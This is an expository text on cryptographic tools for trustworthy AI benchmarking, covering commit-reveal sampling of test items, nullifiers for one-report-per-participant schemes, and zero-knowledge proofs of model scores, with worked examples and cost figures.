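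NoCherry's *Commit-Reveal Protocol Specification*, an earlier draft of the protocol, gives an example with five items, A to E, of which two are to be opened. The first pseudorandom number, 6,916,673,916,840,581,544, leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, so A swaps places with the item four places after it, E. The order is now E, B, C, D, A. The second number leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, the number of places left, so the item three places after B, which is A, moves into second place. The sample is E and A. Anyone who repeats the calculation with the same inputs gets the same two items.

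NoCherry can also select each item independently. It gives every item a pseudorandom number from 0 to 2^64 − 1 and, at a 10 percent rate, selects those whose number falls in the lowest tenth of the range. The sample size then varies, but an owner can commit to items one at a time.

The final check covers the signatures, the authenticity of the beacon value, the arrival time, the selection and the hash of every disclosed problem. It doesn't require contact with any server, so the receipts remain useful after the servers shut down. If the institute fails to open a selected problem, that counts as a failure, which also deters an owner from padding the list with hashes of nonexistent problems.

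### Why the owner names a round in advance

In the earlier draft, each server used the first beacon value after its own registration time. If a file reached one server just before a new value and another just after it, the two servers selected different samples, and the owner could publish the better one. Naming the anchor round in the signed file removes the choice. If a is the anchor round, T(r) is the scheduled time of round r and t is the arrival time on the server's clock, the server accepts the file only if

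- T(a) ≤ t + 1 second
- T(a + 2) > t + 1 second

Suppose round a is due at 12:00:00 and round a + 2 at 12:00:06. An owner who signs the file at 12:00:01 has until 12:00:05 to get it to every server. The remaining second before round a + 2 allows for inaccurate clocks. A server that receives the file after 12:00:05 must reject it rather than switch to another round.

A dishonest server could still accept a file after the beacon value is public and record a false arrival time, and its receipt would not reveal this. Karamuk and colleagues therefore have the reader decide in advance which servers must all provide receipts, so a false date gets through only if all of them collude. The earlier draft accepted a receipt from a single server. Several independent receipts would also be stronger evidence than the dates in Anthropic's vulnerability ledger, which come from the company's own records. A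 blockchain could also provide a shared record, which *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) proposes for the scores that AI judges give.

The salts, which keep outsiders from testing guesses against the list, are another addition since the draft.

### The chance of finding a bad item

Suppose k of the n committed items are bad and the sample contains m items. There are C(n, m) possible samples, where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. Of these, C(n − k, m) contain only good items. All samples are equally likely, so the chance of selecting at least one bad item is

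P = 1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m)

If a test set has ten items, two of them bad, there are 120 possible samples of three. Of these, 56 contain no bad items, so the chance that a random sample includes at least one is 1 − 56/120, or about 53 percent.

The formula is simpler when NoCherry decides on each item separately. Each bad item escapes selection with probability 1 − p, where p is the sampling rate, and all k escape with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of selecting at least one is therefore

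P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Sampling rate | 1 bad item | 5 bad items | 10 bad items | 50 bad items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.89 | over 0.99 |

For a fixed sample of 100 from 1,000 items, the chance of finding at least one bad item is almost the same: 0.10 if the set contains one, 0.65 if it contains ten and 0.996 if it contains fifty. For a given sampling rate and number of bad items, the size of the set makes little difference unless a large share of it is bad. With ten bad items and a 10 percent sample, the chance is 0.67 for a set of 100 and 0.65 for a set of 10,000.

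A 10 percent sample will usually miss a single bad item. This matters little for a benchmark score, since one bad problem in 1,000 can change the score by at most 0.1 percentage points. It matters more in some of the other uses that NoCherry suggests, such as checking whether a company has hidden a report of a critical security flaw, because the auditor may be looking for just one such report.

Finding one bad item also reveals little about a benchmark's overall quality. Readers need an error rate to judge that. If 42 percent of 1,000 items are faulty, a random sample of 100 will estimate that rate with a standard error of about 4.7 percentage points. For a sample of 35 from FrontierMath's 350 problems, the standard error would have been about 8 points, still precise enough to tell 42 percent from 7. These figures assume that reviewers find every fault in the items they see. If they find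 only half, the estimate will be about half the true rate.

Each inspection uses up part of the test. Five independent 10 percent samples would expose about 41 percent of the items. This is less of a problem for the College Board's SAT than for an expert benchmark. The SAT has roughly 20,000 questions by NoCherry's count, so even a 5 percent sample would contain 1,000. After each 10 percent inspection, FrontierMath's owner would have to replace the 35 inspected problems or restrict who sees them.

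### Keeping the best of five draws

A fair draw is of little use if the owner can secretly repeat it. Reordering the list, changing the salts or adding a dummy item changes the file's hash, and therefore the selection. The owner could register five such versions in the same round and publish only the receipts for the most flattering one, much as Meta could test 27 private variants and release one.

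If a single draw catches the owner with probability P, then g independent draws all catch the owner with probability P^g. The owner escapes if at least one draw is clean, which has probability

1 − P^g

With 1,000 items and a sample of 100, this gives:

| Bad items | Escape in one draw | Escape with the best of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | over 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.0045 | 0.022 |

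An owner can't hide a fault as common as FrontierMath's by redrawing the sample. If 420 of the 1,000 items were bad, the owner would need more than 10^23 draws, on average, to get a sample of 100 with no bad items. But the best of five draws would typically show an error rate of about 37 percent, somewhat below the true 42 percent.

Repeated draws also weaken penalties as a deterrent. Suppose a cheater gains G if one bad item escapes inspection and loses R if the inspection finds it, which happens with probability p. Cheating has no expected benefit when pR ≥ (1 − p)G. At a 10 percent sampling rate, the penalty must therefore be at least nine times the gain. With five hidden draws, the inspection finds the item only if all five select it, which has a probability of 0.00001, so the penalty must be at least 99,999 times the gain.

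An early project page from NoCherry suggests that the owner of a single file commit to it repeatedly, because with a 10 percent chance of selection in each round, there is a 65 percent chance that the beacon will select it at least once in ten rounds. This works only if the owner publishes every receipt, since an owner who can hide receipts gets ten chances to avoid inspection.

### One name, one draw

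Karamuk and colleagues address this by naming each inspection in advance. The name consists of the owner's public key, a label for the series of inspections and a sequence number. An honest server registers only one file under each name. The reader fixes the name and the required servers beforehand, and accepts a result only if all those servers have signed receipts for the same file.

Suppose the reader requires receipts from servers A, B and C, and only B is honest. The owner can register five versions with A and C, but B will sign only the first one it receives, so only that version can get all three receipts. The owner has to choose it before the beacon value appears, because B rejects late files.

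The owner could still evade the inspection. The owner learns the selection as soon as the beacon value appears, before the reader has seen any receipt. If the selection includes bad items, the owner could discard the receipts, claim that server C never answered and ask for a new name. With ten bad items among 1,000, an owner free to repeat this would need about three attempts on average to get a clean sample.

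The reader therefore asks every required server for its signed list of registrations. If any server holds a file that the owner signed under the agreed name, that file is the inspection, and the owner must produce the full set of receipts and items for it. The inspection fails if the owner does not produce them, or if two servers hold different files under the name. The owner may use a new name only if all the servers respond and none of them lists the old one. The reader has to ask while the servers still hold the files. In the earlier draft, servers keep them for one month by default.

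An honest owner can fail this test because a real fault at one server counts the same as an abandoned draw. Allowing more time between the commitment and the beacon value would make these failures rarer. Excusing them would again let owners abandon a draw and redraw without penalty, since readers can't tell a real fault from an invented one.

Names don't protect against somebody who knows the beacon values in advance. An owner working with 12 corrupt drand nodes could try new salts on a private computer until the selection contained no bad items, then register only that version, so every server would see a single registration, made on time. Finding such a salt would take about three tries with ten bad items and about 220 with fifty.

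### Tests with three local servers

Karamuk and colleagues measured how often servers would disagree by running three of them on a local testbed connected to the live beacon. They sent each file to the servers with artificial delays of up to three seconds between the first server and the last. Without an anchor round, the servers split between two beacon values in 211 of 420 trials, and in 208 of those the two values selected different items.

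With the anchor round, the servers never disagreed in 630 trials. They accepted 807 of 1,890 submissions, all for the correct round. The acceptance rate is low partly because the team deliberately delayed the files by one to six seconds in 420 trials to test whether the servers would reject late ones. The rule itself guarantees that accepting servers agree, so these trials mainly confirm that the program applies the rule correctly.

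Getting all three servers to accept was harder. When the owner's software took the anchor from a public relay's "latest" value, which was often out of date, all three accepted in 39 of 70 trials without a deliberate hold. When the software also used its own clock, all three accepted in 126 of 140. The 14 failures all occurred when the artificial delay between servers was 2.5 or 3 seconds. The tests did not measure delays over long distances or differences between independent clocks. Under the naming rule, an honest owner could lose an inspection for each incomplete registration.

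NoCherry needs little computation. On a laptop, salting and hashing a list of 100,000 item hashes takes 0.2 seconds. Checking a receipt offline takes 0.12 seconds for a fixed-size sample and 0.24 seconds if the selection treats each item separately. The commitment contains the whole list, so it takes up about 67 bytes per item, or 6.7 megabytes in total. Karamuk and colleagues plan to shrink it with a Merkle tree. For an expert benchmark, the main burden would be the reviewers' time, since each problem may take hours to review.

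### Which set and whose key

As of November 2026, nobody had used the current version of NoCherry in production. Its first planned use is a video benchmark in which several institutions each hold private test cases. The institutions would commit to the cases and to the models' responses, and the benchmark's rules would require them to open whatever the beacon value selects.

NoCherry proves that the sample came fairly from the committed set, but not that the owner used that set for scoring. The institute could commit to 1,000 carefully checked problems, pass the inspection and test models on 1,000 others. It could also leave its worst problems out of the committed set. Karamuk and colleagues compare this with election audits, where a random sample of ballots can't show that the pile was complete, so officials must separately check how the ballots were stored. For a benchmark, somebody would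 have to compare the committed set with the questions the models received. Committing to the models' responses helps, because a reviewer can then rescore the answer in each opened case, but an owner could still leave out whole cases.

The limit on repeated draws works only if the owner has one key. Anyone can generate a new key for free, and a server treats the same data under a new key as a new inspection. The video benchmark is meant to avoid this by inviting institutions individually and allowing each one node under one identity. A benchmark open to anonymous contributors needs another way to detect that two submissions come from the same participant.

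## Nullifiers: detecting a second use without identifying the user

NoCherry limits each owner to one draw per inspection, but only if readers know which key belongs to which owner. Some participants would prefer to stay anonymous. A lab might report a poor score on a shared benchmark, or a reviewer might criticise a large company's test, only if nobody can trace the statement to them. But anonymous participants can report or vote repeatedly unless someone can detect repeats.

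A nullifier is a tag that a participant computes from a secret and a stated context, such as "benchmark version 3". The same secret and context always give the same tag, so a repeated tag reveals a second use without identifying the participant. Digital payments and anonymous voting already use nullifiers. As of December 2026, no AI evaluation system in regular use was publicly known to use them. Pardasani and Singh, for example, rely on commitments instead. The benchmark uses described here are therefore proposals, and the worked examples are illustrations.

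### Serial numbers in Zerocash

A digital coin is data, so its owner could copy it and spend it twice. Bitcoin prevents this by recording every payment in a public ledger, but the ledger also lets strangers trace payments. *Zerocash* (Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues, 2014) describes a currency that hides the sender, recipient and amount of a payment and still detects double spending.

In the simplest version of the design, every coin is worth one bitcoin. To create a coin, the owner picks a random serial number sn and a random value r, pays one bitcoin into a common pool and posts a commitment to sn, with r as the salt. To spend the coin, the owner reveals sn and attaches a zk-SNARK proving that some commitment on the ledger contains this serial number, without revealing which one. If sn is already on the ledger, the network discards the payment.

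This version fails when a coin changes hands. If Alice creates a coin and gives it to Bob, Alice knows its serial number, so she can see when Bob spends it, or spend it first. The full design therefore computes the serial number from the current owner's secret key:

sn = PRF_k(ρ)

Here k is the key, ρ is a random value stored with the coin, and PRF is a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Alice can choose ρ, but she can't compute sn without Bob's key.

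The commitments are stored in a Merkle tree with room for 2^64 coins. A payment was smaller than one kilobyte and took under 6 milliseconds to check. In Zerocoin, an earlier system, the proof alone exceeded 45 kilobytes and took 450 milliseconds to check. The revealed number is called a nullifier in newer payment systems, including one described by OpenZeppelin (2026).

### One signal per topic in Semaphore

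Semaphore applies the same idea to people. It lets a member of a group send a message, such as a vote, and prove that a member sent it without revealing which one. Each member can send one valid message per topic. Semaphore's *How it works*, which describes the first version, calls the topic an "external nullifier". The current version calls it a "scope", and Semaphore suggests using a ballot's identification number as the scope.

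For a benchmark, a similar construction would work as follows:

1. Each member picks two long random secrets, k and r, and gives a registry the commitment C = H(k, r), where H is a hash function.
2. The registry checks that the member is entitled to join and adds C to a public Merkle tree.
3. To report in context e, the member computes the nullifier N = PRF_k(e).
4. The member publishes N, the result and a zero-knowledge proof of this statement: "I know k and r such that H(k, r) is in the tree and PRF_k(e) = N."
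5. The registry checks the proof and looks for N among the tags already used in context e. It accepts a new tag and rejects a repeated one.

The first half of the statement keeps out non-members, who could otherwise invent a k, and the second half prevents a member from attaching a random N to each report. A member can't switch to another k either, because the commitment is binding. The proof must also cover the result, or somebody could copy a lab's tag and proof onto a different score. Semaphore's *Circuits* includes the message in the proof to prevent such tampering.

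The tag must not depend on anything a member can vary. *A Lightweight Ethereum Voting Prototype for Hospital Ethics Committees* (2026) computes its tag from the voter's address, the case number and a random salt generated by the voter. A voter could get a new tag by choosing a new salt, so the system also needs a list of the addresses that have voted on each case. *TrustRate* (2024), a design for anonymous reviews, points out a similar flaw in an earlier signature scheme whose tag depended on the message. Under that scheme, a lab that reported 82 percent and then 85 percent would produce two tags. The flaw does little harm in a yes-or-no poll, because someone who votes both ways cancels their own vote.

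A laptop takes about half a second to produce a Semaphore proof, even for a group of a million. But these proofs depend on public parameters, and anyone who kept the secret values used to create them could forge proofs. A forger could submit unlimited reports but could not learn who made the genuine ones. More than 400 people helped create the current parameters in a ceremony that ended in July 2024. The ceremony is safe if at least one of them destroyed their secret value.

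### Why nobody can link two contexts

A lab's tags for version 3 and version 4 look like two unrelated random numbers to anyone without k. An outsider who could reliably match them could also tell the PRF's outputs from random ones, which a secure PRF rules out. The commitment C doesn't help an outsider match the tags either, because the proof hides which entry in the tree it is about.

This protection requires k to be long and random. If labs derived k from their own names, an outsider could compute every lab's tag and compare it with the published ones. Anyone who steals a lab's k can compute that lab's tags and identify all of its past reports.

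The context must also be unique. A proposed addition to Semaphore's documentation warns that one member's tags in two groups will match if both groups use the same scope, because the formula for the tag doesn't include the group. Using only "version 3" as the context could therefore link a lab's reports on two different benchmarks, so the context must include the benchmark's name.

### An illustration with five labs

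Suppose five labs share a private benchmark, and each may publish one anonymous result per version. To keep the arithmetic small, let the PRF be

N = b^k mod 23

where b is 2 for version 3 and 3 for version 4. The labs' secrets and tags are:

| Lab | Secret k | Tag for version 3 | Tag for version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 6 | 18 | 16 |
| C | 7 | 13 | 2 |
| D | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| E | 10 | 12 | 8 |

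Lab C's tag for version 3, for example, is 2^7 mod 23 = 13. With numbers this small, anyone could try every possible secret, so a real system would use far larger numbers.

The registry then receives four reports, each with a valid proof:

| Report | Version | Tag | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 13 | 71% | Accepted |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 78% | Accepted |
| 3 | 3 | 13 | 82% | Rejected: tag 13 already used |
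| 4 | 4 | 2 | 80% | Accepted |

Lab C sent reports 1, 3 and 4. It couldn't disguise report 3, because 13 is the only tag it can prove valid for version 3. Report 4 is valid because version 4 is a new context. An observer can see that reports 1 and 3 came from the same lab, but can't tell that the lab was C or that it also sent report 4.

But a group of five gives its members little privacy. A random guess at a report's sender is right one time in five. If the other four labs announce their own scores, the remaining score must be Lab C's. A report that arrives an hour after a product launch could also reveal its sender. The proposed text for Semaphore's documentation calls privacy minimal in groups of fewer than 10 and recommends at least 500 members for uses such as whistleblowing. There are far fewer than 500 leading AI developers, so anonymous reporting suits a large group of reviewers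 better.

### Making a second report expose its sender

The registry in the example only rejects a repeat. In *ZK API Usage Credits*, Crapis and Buterin propose a harsher rule for people who pay for language-model queries anonymously. A customer deposits money in advance and uses a numbered ticket for each query. A customer who uses one ticket for two different queries reveals their secret key, and anyone who finds the key can claim the deposit.

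This works because each query discloses one point on a secret line:

y = k + a · x

In the equation y = k + ax, k is the customer's key, a is a hash of k and the ticket number, and x is a hash of the query. Two points determine a line, so two different queries on the same ticket reveal k. If k = 7 and a = 4, a query with x = 2 gives y = 15, and a different query on the same ticket with x = 5 gives y = 27. The slope is (27 − 15)/(5 − 2) = 4, so k = 15 − 4 × 2 = 7. Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders.

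A benchmark could use its version number in place of the ticket number and a hash of the report in place of x. A lab that reported two different scores for version 3 would then identify itself, even if it sent them to two registries that compared their lists only months later. Sending the same report twice by accident would be harmless, because it gives the same point. The penalty for reporting two different scores might be too harsh, though, because anyone with k could identify every report the lab had ever made, including those that followed the rules.

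Crapis and Buterin's proposal hides who pays for a query but not what the query says. Commenters objected that the content of a regular customer's queries would identify them anyway, and that response times could help link queries. A benchmark score contains much less text, but an unusual result could still point to one lab.

### One vote per reviewer

Reviewers of private test items could use "item 212, first review" as the context. Each reviewer could then rate the item only once, and nobody could link that rating to the reviewer's ratings of other items. *SmartphoneDemocracy* (2025) proposes the same construction for elections, where the tag is a hash of the voter's secret and the election's identifier.

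Unlinkable ratings would conflict with PeerBench's reviewer reputations, which require someone to link each reviewer's ratings. A benchmark owner would have to either give up individual reputations or add another proof for those reputations.

Public rankings also need to limit votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes Chatbot Arena as vulnerable to people who vote to raise or lower a particular model's rank rather than to report which reply was better. A limit of one vote per person would stop genuine users from voting on many comparisons. The site could instead allow each person 20 votes a day by numbering the contexts from "3 December, vote 1" to "3 December, vote 20". It would also have to ensure that each person enrolled only once.

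World ID, a system that enrols people with an eye-scanning device called the Orb, tries to provide that. It derives its nullifier from the user, the website and the action, so a website can detect when someone repeats an action without learning who they are. Version 4.0 came out in April 2026 and works with the video service Zoom and the signature service DocuSign, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. World ID could stop one person from voting under 50 names, but it couldn't stop a company from paying 50 people to vote.

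The closest known attempt in AI evaluation is *Zero Guard*, a prototype from an ETHGlobal hackathon. *Zero Guard* describes a network of volunteers who test how AI models respond to harmful requests and use Semaphore identities to vote anonymously on how a model should behave. The team deployed the part that handles vote commitments on the test versions of five blockchains.

### Duplicate items in a pooled test set

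A test owner may also want to detect when two contributors submit the same item. Suppose several medical institutes pool their private test questions without showing them to one another. If three institutes have copied the same question from a textbook, it counts three times in the score. To detect this, the tag has to be derived from the item instead of the contributor, so that identical items get identical tags.

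A plain hash doesn't keep a question confidential, because anyone could hash a list of published questions and look for a match. Salting each question separately would hide duplicates, because identical questions would get different tags. If all questions shared one salt, every contributor would know it and could run the same test.

The tag therefore needs a key that no contributor holds. A key server could compute the tag, but the institutes don't want to show the server their questions. An oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF) solves this. *RFC 9497*, by Davidson, Faz-Hernandez and colleagues, defines it as a protocol in which the contributor learns the output but nothing about the key, and the server learns neither the input nor the output.

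In this illustration, two institutes have the same question, which a public rule turns into the number 9. The server's key is K = 3, and all arithmetic is modulo 23.

| | Institute A | Institute B |
|---|---|---|
| Random blinding number | 2 | 7 |
| Sent to the server | 9^2 → 12 | 9^7 → 4 |
| Returned by the server | 12^3 → 3 | 4^3 → 18 |
| Power that undoes the blinding | 6 | 8 |
| Tag | 3^6 → 16 | 18^8 → 16 |

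Both institutes get 16, which is also the remainder of 9^3, so the pool can detect the duplicate. The server received only 12 and 4. Raising to the sixth power undoes the blinding number 2 because the powers of 9 repeat every 11 steps and 2 × 6 = 12 is one more than 11. For Institute B, raising to the eighth power undoes the blinding number 7 because 7 × 8 = 56 is one more than 55, a multiple of 11.

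A server that used a different key for each institute would hide the duplicates. Davidson and colleagues therefore include a verifiable version, which lets institutes check that the server used a particular key. This check doesn't catch an institute that publishes a random number instead of the correct tag. To prevent that, each institute could commit to its items and prove in zero knowledge that every tag matches its committed item.

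### Who holds the key

Anyone with the key K can guess questions, compute their tags and compare them with the published ones. *Web2 Nullifiers using vOPRF*, which applies OPRFs to accounts such as Google's, raises the same risk for a single server that holds the key and recommends dividing the work among several servers. In EthSystems' *vOPRF Nullifiers*, each committee member holds a share of the key, and a contributor combines replies from a minimum number of members. World ID also computes its nullifiers with a set of OPRF servers, according to its *Module nullifier*.

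Contributors can still guess by asking the committee for tags, so EthSystems limits queries. An institute with 1,000 questions needs 1,000 tags. If the committee allows it 2,000, it has 1,000 left for guesses, far too few to work through a list of a million. This is an advantage over Hashmarks, where nobody can refuse a guess.

An institute also learns from every duplicate that someone else has the same question. It could submit questions just to check whether others have them, though each attempt would use up one of its tags.

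OPRF tags catch only exact copies. The institutes can agree to ignore capital letters, spaces and punctuation, but paraphrases such as "A train covers 60 km in 45 minutes" and "In three quarters of an hour, a train travels 60 km" will still get unrelated tags, as will copies with different numbers. The pool could tag every run of eight words, which would catch partial copies, but short phrases are easier to guess than whole questions. A person or program would have to compare what two questions mean to recognise a full paraphrase.

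### One report after 27 runs

Nullifiers count only the results a lab reports, so they can't detect unreported test runs. A lab with its own copy of the shared benchmark could test 27 versions of a model, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena, and publish only the best score with a valid tag. The registry would accept the score because it had received only one report.

A stricter registry could require the tag before the test instead of after it. A lab would then have to use its only tag for version 3 to receive the questions. It couldn't request them twice, but once it had them it could run the test as often as it liked. The tag limits the number of runs only if someone other than the lab runs the test and requires a new tag each time.

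*TRUST* (2026), a proposal for decentralised AI services, tries to limit selective reporting without nullifiers. Developers register a hash of each model and pay a deposit before the test, and withdrawing a model invalidates its score. The record of each evaluation stays public, but it doesn't include tests that a developer ran before registering, and everyone can see who registered.

Labs can also choose not to report. If the registry holds four tags for version 3, readers know that one of the five labs hasn't reported, but not which one. A lab could also report 95 percent without running the test. Its tag would still be valid, and its anonymity would protect it if somebody later discovered the score was false.

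### One lab with several identities

A member who enrols under several names gets a separate tag for each. A lab with three identities could report three results for version 3, then prove that it had submitted the best one and not disclose the others. It could also vote three times in a ballot. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such attacks become when anyone can join. The study covered ERC-8004, a standard for rating AI agents on public blockchains, from its launch in January 2026 to 13 May. ERC-8004 identifies reviewers by their blockchain addresses, which anyone can create for free.

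| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback after removing them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of manipulating a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The exact shares depend on how the team identified coordination, but manipulation was clearly common and cost almost nothing. Nullifiers would not have helped, because each fake reviewer would have had its own valid secret.

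Enrolment is easier to control for five well-known companies than for an open network. The hospital voting prototype would allow each person one active account, split enrolment between different people, and keep an identity register that auditors can inspect. For AI labs, the registry's operators would also have to decide whether a subsidiary counts as a separate member. Even then, a lab that doesn't plan to report could lend its secret to another lab, which could submit two valid reports that appear to come from different members.

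Lost secrets create a similar loophole. If Lab C says it has lost its secret and enrols a new one, it gets a new tag for version 3. The registry can't check whether Lab C has already reported, because the old tag is anonymous. The registry could let the new secret take effect only from version 4, but an honest lab that lost its secret before reporting would then miss version 3.

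## Zero-knowledge proofs of a benchmark score

A lab with a valid nullifier can still report 95 percent on a test it never ran. To rule this out, the lab must show that its model produced the answers, and usually wants to do so without handing over the model. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presented the first practical system that could do this for many kinds of model. Earlier researchers had mostly written proofs for one kind of network at a time and had mentioned accuracy claims only as a possible use. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls the task "verifiable testing" and distinguishes it from proving a single output or a whole training run.

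The developer first publishes a commitment C to the model's weights w, using a salt r. Suppose the test D is public and has N questions. The developer then proves this statement:

There are w and r such that

- C = H(r, w), and
- the model with weights w answers at least τ · N of the questions in D correctly.

Everyone knows C, D, the threshold τ and the model's architecture, but only the developer knows w and r. For a claim of 410 correct answers out of 500, τ is 0.82. *Artemis* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) points out that without C, the verifier would not know which model the developer had used. The developer could even use different weights for each question.

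### Turning a model into equations

A zk-SNARK proves equations between whole numbers, but models calculate with fractions. The developer therefore multiplies every number by a scale and rounds it, a step called quantization. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) explain the arithmetic in *Certified but Private*. With a scale of 100, for example, 0.37 becomes 37 and 1.25 becomes 125. Their product, 4,625, has a scale of 10,000. Dividing by 100 and rounding down gives 46, which represents 0.46 instead of the exact 0.4625.

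Additions and multiplications translate directly into equations. For other operations, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table of allowed pairs.

A toy model shows how this produces a score. It has two secret weights, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. It calculates z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The test has four items:

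| x₁, x₂ | z | Model's answer a | Reference answer y | Mark b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For each item, the circuit contains the equation for z, a table lookup for the pair (z, a), and the equation b = 1 − (a − y)², which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Another equation adds the four values of b to get s = 3, and a lookup confirms that s − 3 is 0 or 1. Other equations recompute C from the weights and the salt. The verifier learns that the model got at least 75 percent of the items right, but does not learn the weights or which item the model missed.

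These proofs calculate with remainders after division by a prime, so different totals can be indistinguishable. If the prime were 23, totals of 2 and 25 would have the same remainder, and a developer could pass off one as the other. Real systems use much larger primes, but the numbers inside a language model are also large. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about 2^31, and one step of the model can add up 32,768 products and reach 2^29. The circuit must therefore prove that no intermediate value is large enough to wrap around.

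### What the 2024 system could prove

South and colleagues used ezkl, a toolkit that some of them had developed. It works in four steps:

1. The toolkit reads the model from a standard file format and builds the circuit. It produces a large proving key for the developer and a small verification key for everyone else.
2. The developer runs the model on the test in the ordinary way and rounds the inputs and outputs. Rounding can change an output by a few percent, so the developer checks the score before paying for any proofs.
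3. For each question, the developer produces a zk-SNARK showing that the model with the published hash gives this output.
4. The developer combines the proofs into one claim about the score.

They measured the third step on a range of small models:

| Model | Parameters | Proving time per output | Proof size | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 30 | 0.1 s | 13 KB | 0.7 MB |
| Random forest | 80 | 2.9 s | 26 KB | 276 MB |
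| Simple neural network | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 21 KB | 14 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 15 KB | 390 MB |
| LSTM, an older type of text model | 29,000 | 35 s | 41 KB | 4.1 GB |
| Image generator | 1.07 million | 142 s | 1.9 MB | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT, a small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 0.7 MB | 219 GB |

Checking a proof took less than three seconds in every case. Producing one was hard mainly because the proving key has to fit in memory, so the team used a machine with one terabyte of memory. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a later system that proves each layer of a model separately, as South and colleagues had suggested. The paper reports that ezkl's single large circuit ran out of memory on a 64-gigabyte machine at layer widths above 512, which is less than the width of the smallest GPT-2.

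Proving time depends more on the number of operations than on the number of parameters. nanoGPT has a quarter of the image generator's parameters but needs almost five times as many equations, and its proof took 20 times as long. Part of the difference arises because the system pads the number of equations to the next power of two, which raised nanoGPT's total from 9.4 million to 16.8 million.

Each token a language model writes also requires its own proof. At 46 minutes per token, proving the answers to 500 multiple-choice questions would have taken 16 days on one machine if each answer were one token, and 44 years if each were 1,000 tokens. The developer can divide the proofs among many machines, because the ordinary run has already produced all the tokens.

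The simplest way to combine the proofs is to publish them all and let readers count the correct answers. This reveals every output, which a competitor could use to train a copy of the model. Another circuit can check all the proofs and reveal only the score, but this takes more computation and hides useful detail. South and colleagues note that the individual outputs of a face-recognition model could show that it works much better on white and male faces than on others.

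### Predict, then prove

A developer could prove a good score for one model and then serve customers a cheaper one. South and colleagues let users detect this by challenging any reply. The provider must then prove that the model with the published hash gives that reply to that prompt. They call the approach "predict, then prove" because the user gets the reply at once and any proof follows minutes or hours later.

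A successful proof shows only that the committed model can produce the reply, not that it did so at the time. If a cheaper model happened to give the same reply, the provider would pass. Suppose a cheaper model handles 10 percent of requests and its replies differ from the committed model's half the time. A random challenge then fails with probability 0.05, and 60 challenges catch the provider with probability

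1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

South and colleagues suggest paying users a reward when a challenge fails. In this example, a user who pays for the proofs would need a reward of 20 times the cost of a proof to break even.

A model's wording often depends partly on random numbers, so the provider must not be able to choose them afterwards. Solberg's system derives them from a value that the customer sends with the request.

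### When the test is secret too

If the test owner wants to keep D hidden, the owner publishes a commitment C_D instead, with its own salt q. The statement becomes:

There are w, r, D and q such that

- C = H(r, w),
- C_D = H(q, D), and
- the model with weights w answers at least τ · N of the questions in D correctly.

A reader learns almost nothing from this alone, because D could consist of 500 easy sums. South and colleagues call such results "information-free in a vacuum". They become useful when several models are scored on the test with the same commitment C_D, or when the commitment comes from a regulator or another owner whom readers trust. The owner can also separately prove facts about the hidden test, such as that all 500 questions are different.

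Whoever produces the proof needs both secrets. A company that wrote its own test has both, but in the example of the institute and the company, each has only one, so the institute would have to show the company its problems. The proof would then keep the test secret from the public but not from the company. To keep it secret from the company too, the two sides would need to compute the proof jointly without sharing their inputs, which takes more computation, or use a secure enclave.

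The weights stay hidden, but the circuit's form reveals the model's architecture, such as whether it is a transformer. Lycklama and colleagues note that ezkl leaves the random blinding values out of its commitment to the weights, which saves effort. Without those values, anyone who suspects that a secret model is a copy of a public one can compute the public model's commitment and compare the two commitments.

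### From 250,000 parameters to 400 billion

Researchers soon wrote provers specifically for language models and ran them on graphics processors. One of these, zkLLM (2024), could handle models with up to 13 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, where it took 388 seconds to produce a 183-kilobyte proof.

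In November 2026, Solberg reported proofs for Qwen2.5-32B, an open Chinese model with about 32 billion parameters. One graphics processor took 92.5 seconds to prove a sequence of 4,096 tokens, which cost 6.4 cents at public rental prices, or about $16 per million tokens. For a test of 500 questions with 4,096 tokens each, the proofs would cost $32, take 13 hours and fill 66 gigabytes. Checking them on one processor core would take more than two and a half hours.

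Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. A developer that proved 500 answers per test would reach that number after 40 tests. The system is therefore currently better suited to open models, where the proofs are used to check whether a provider really ran the model.

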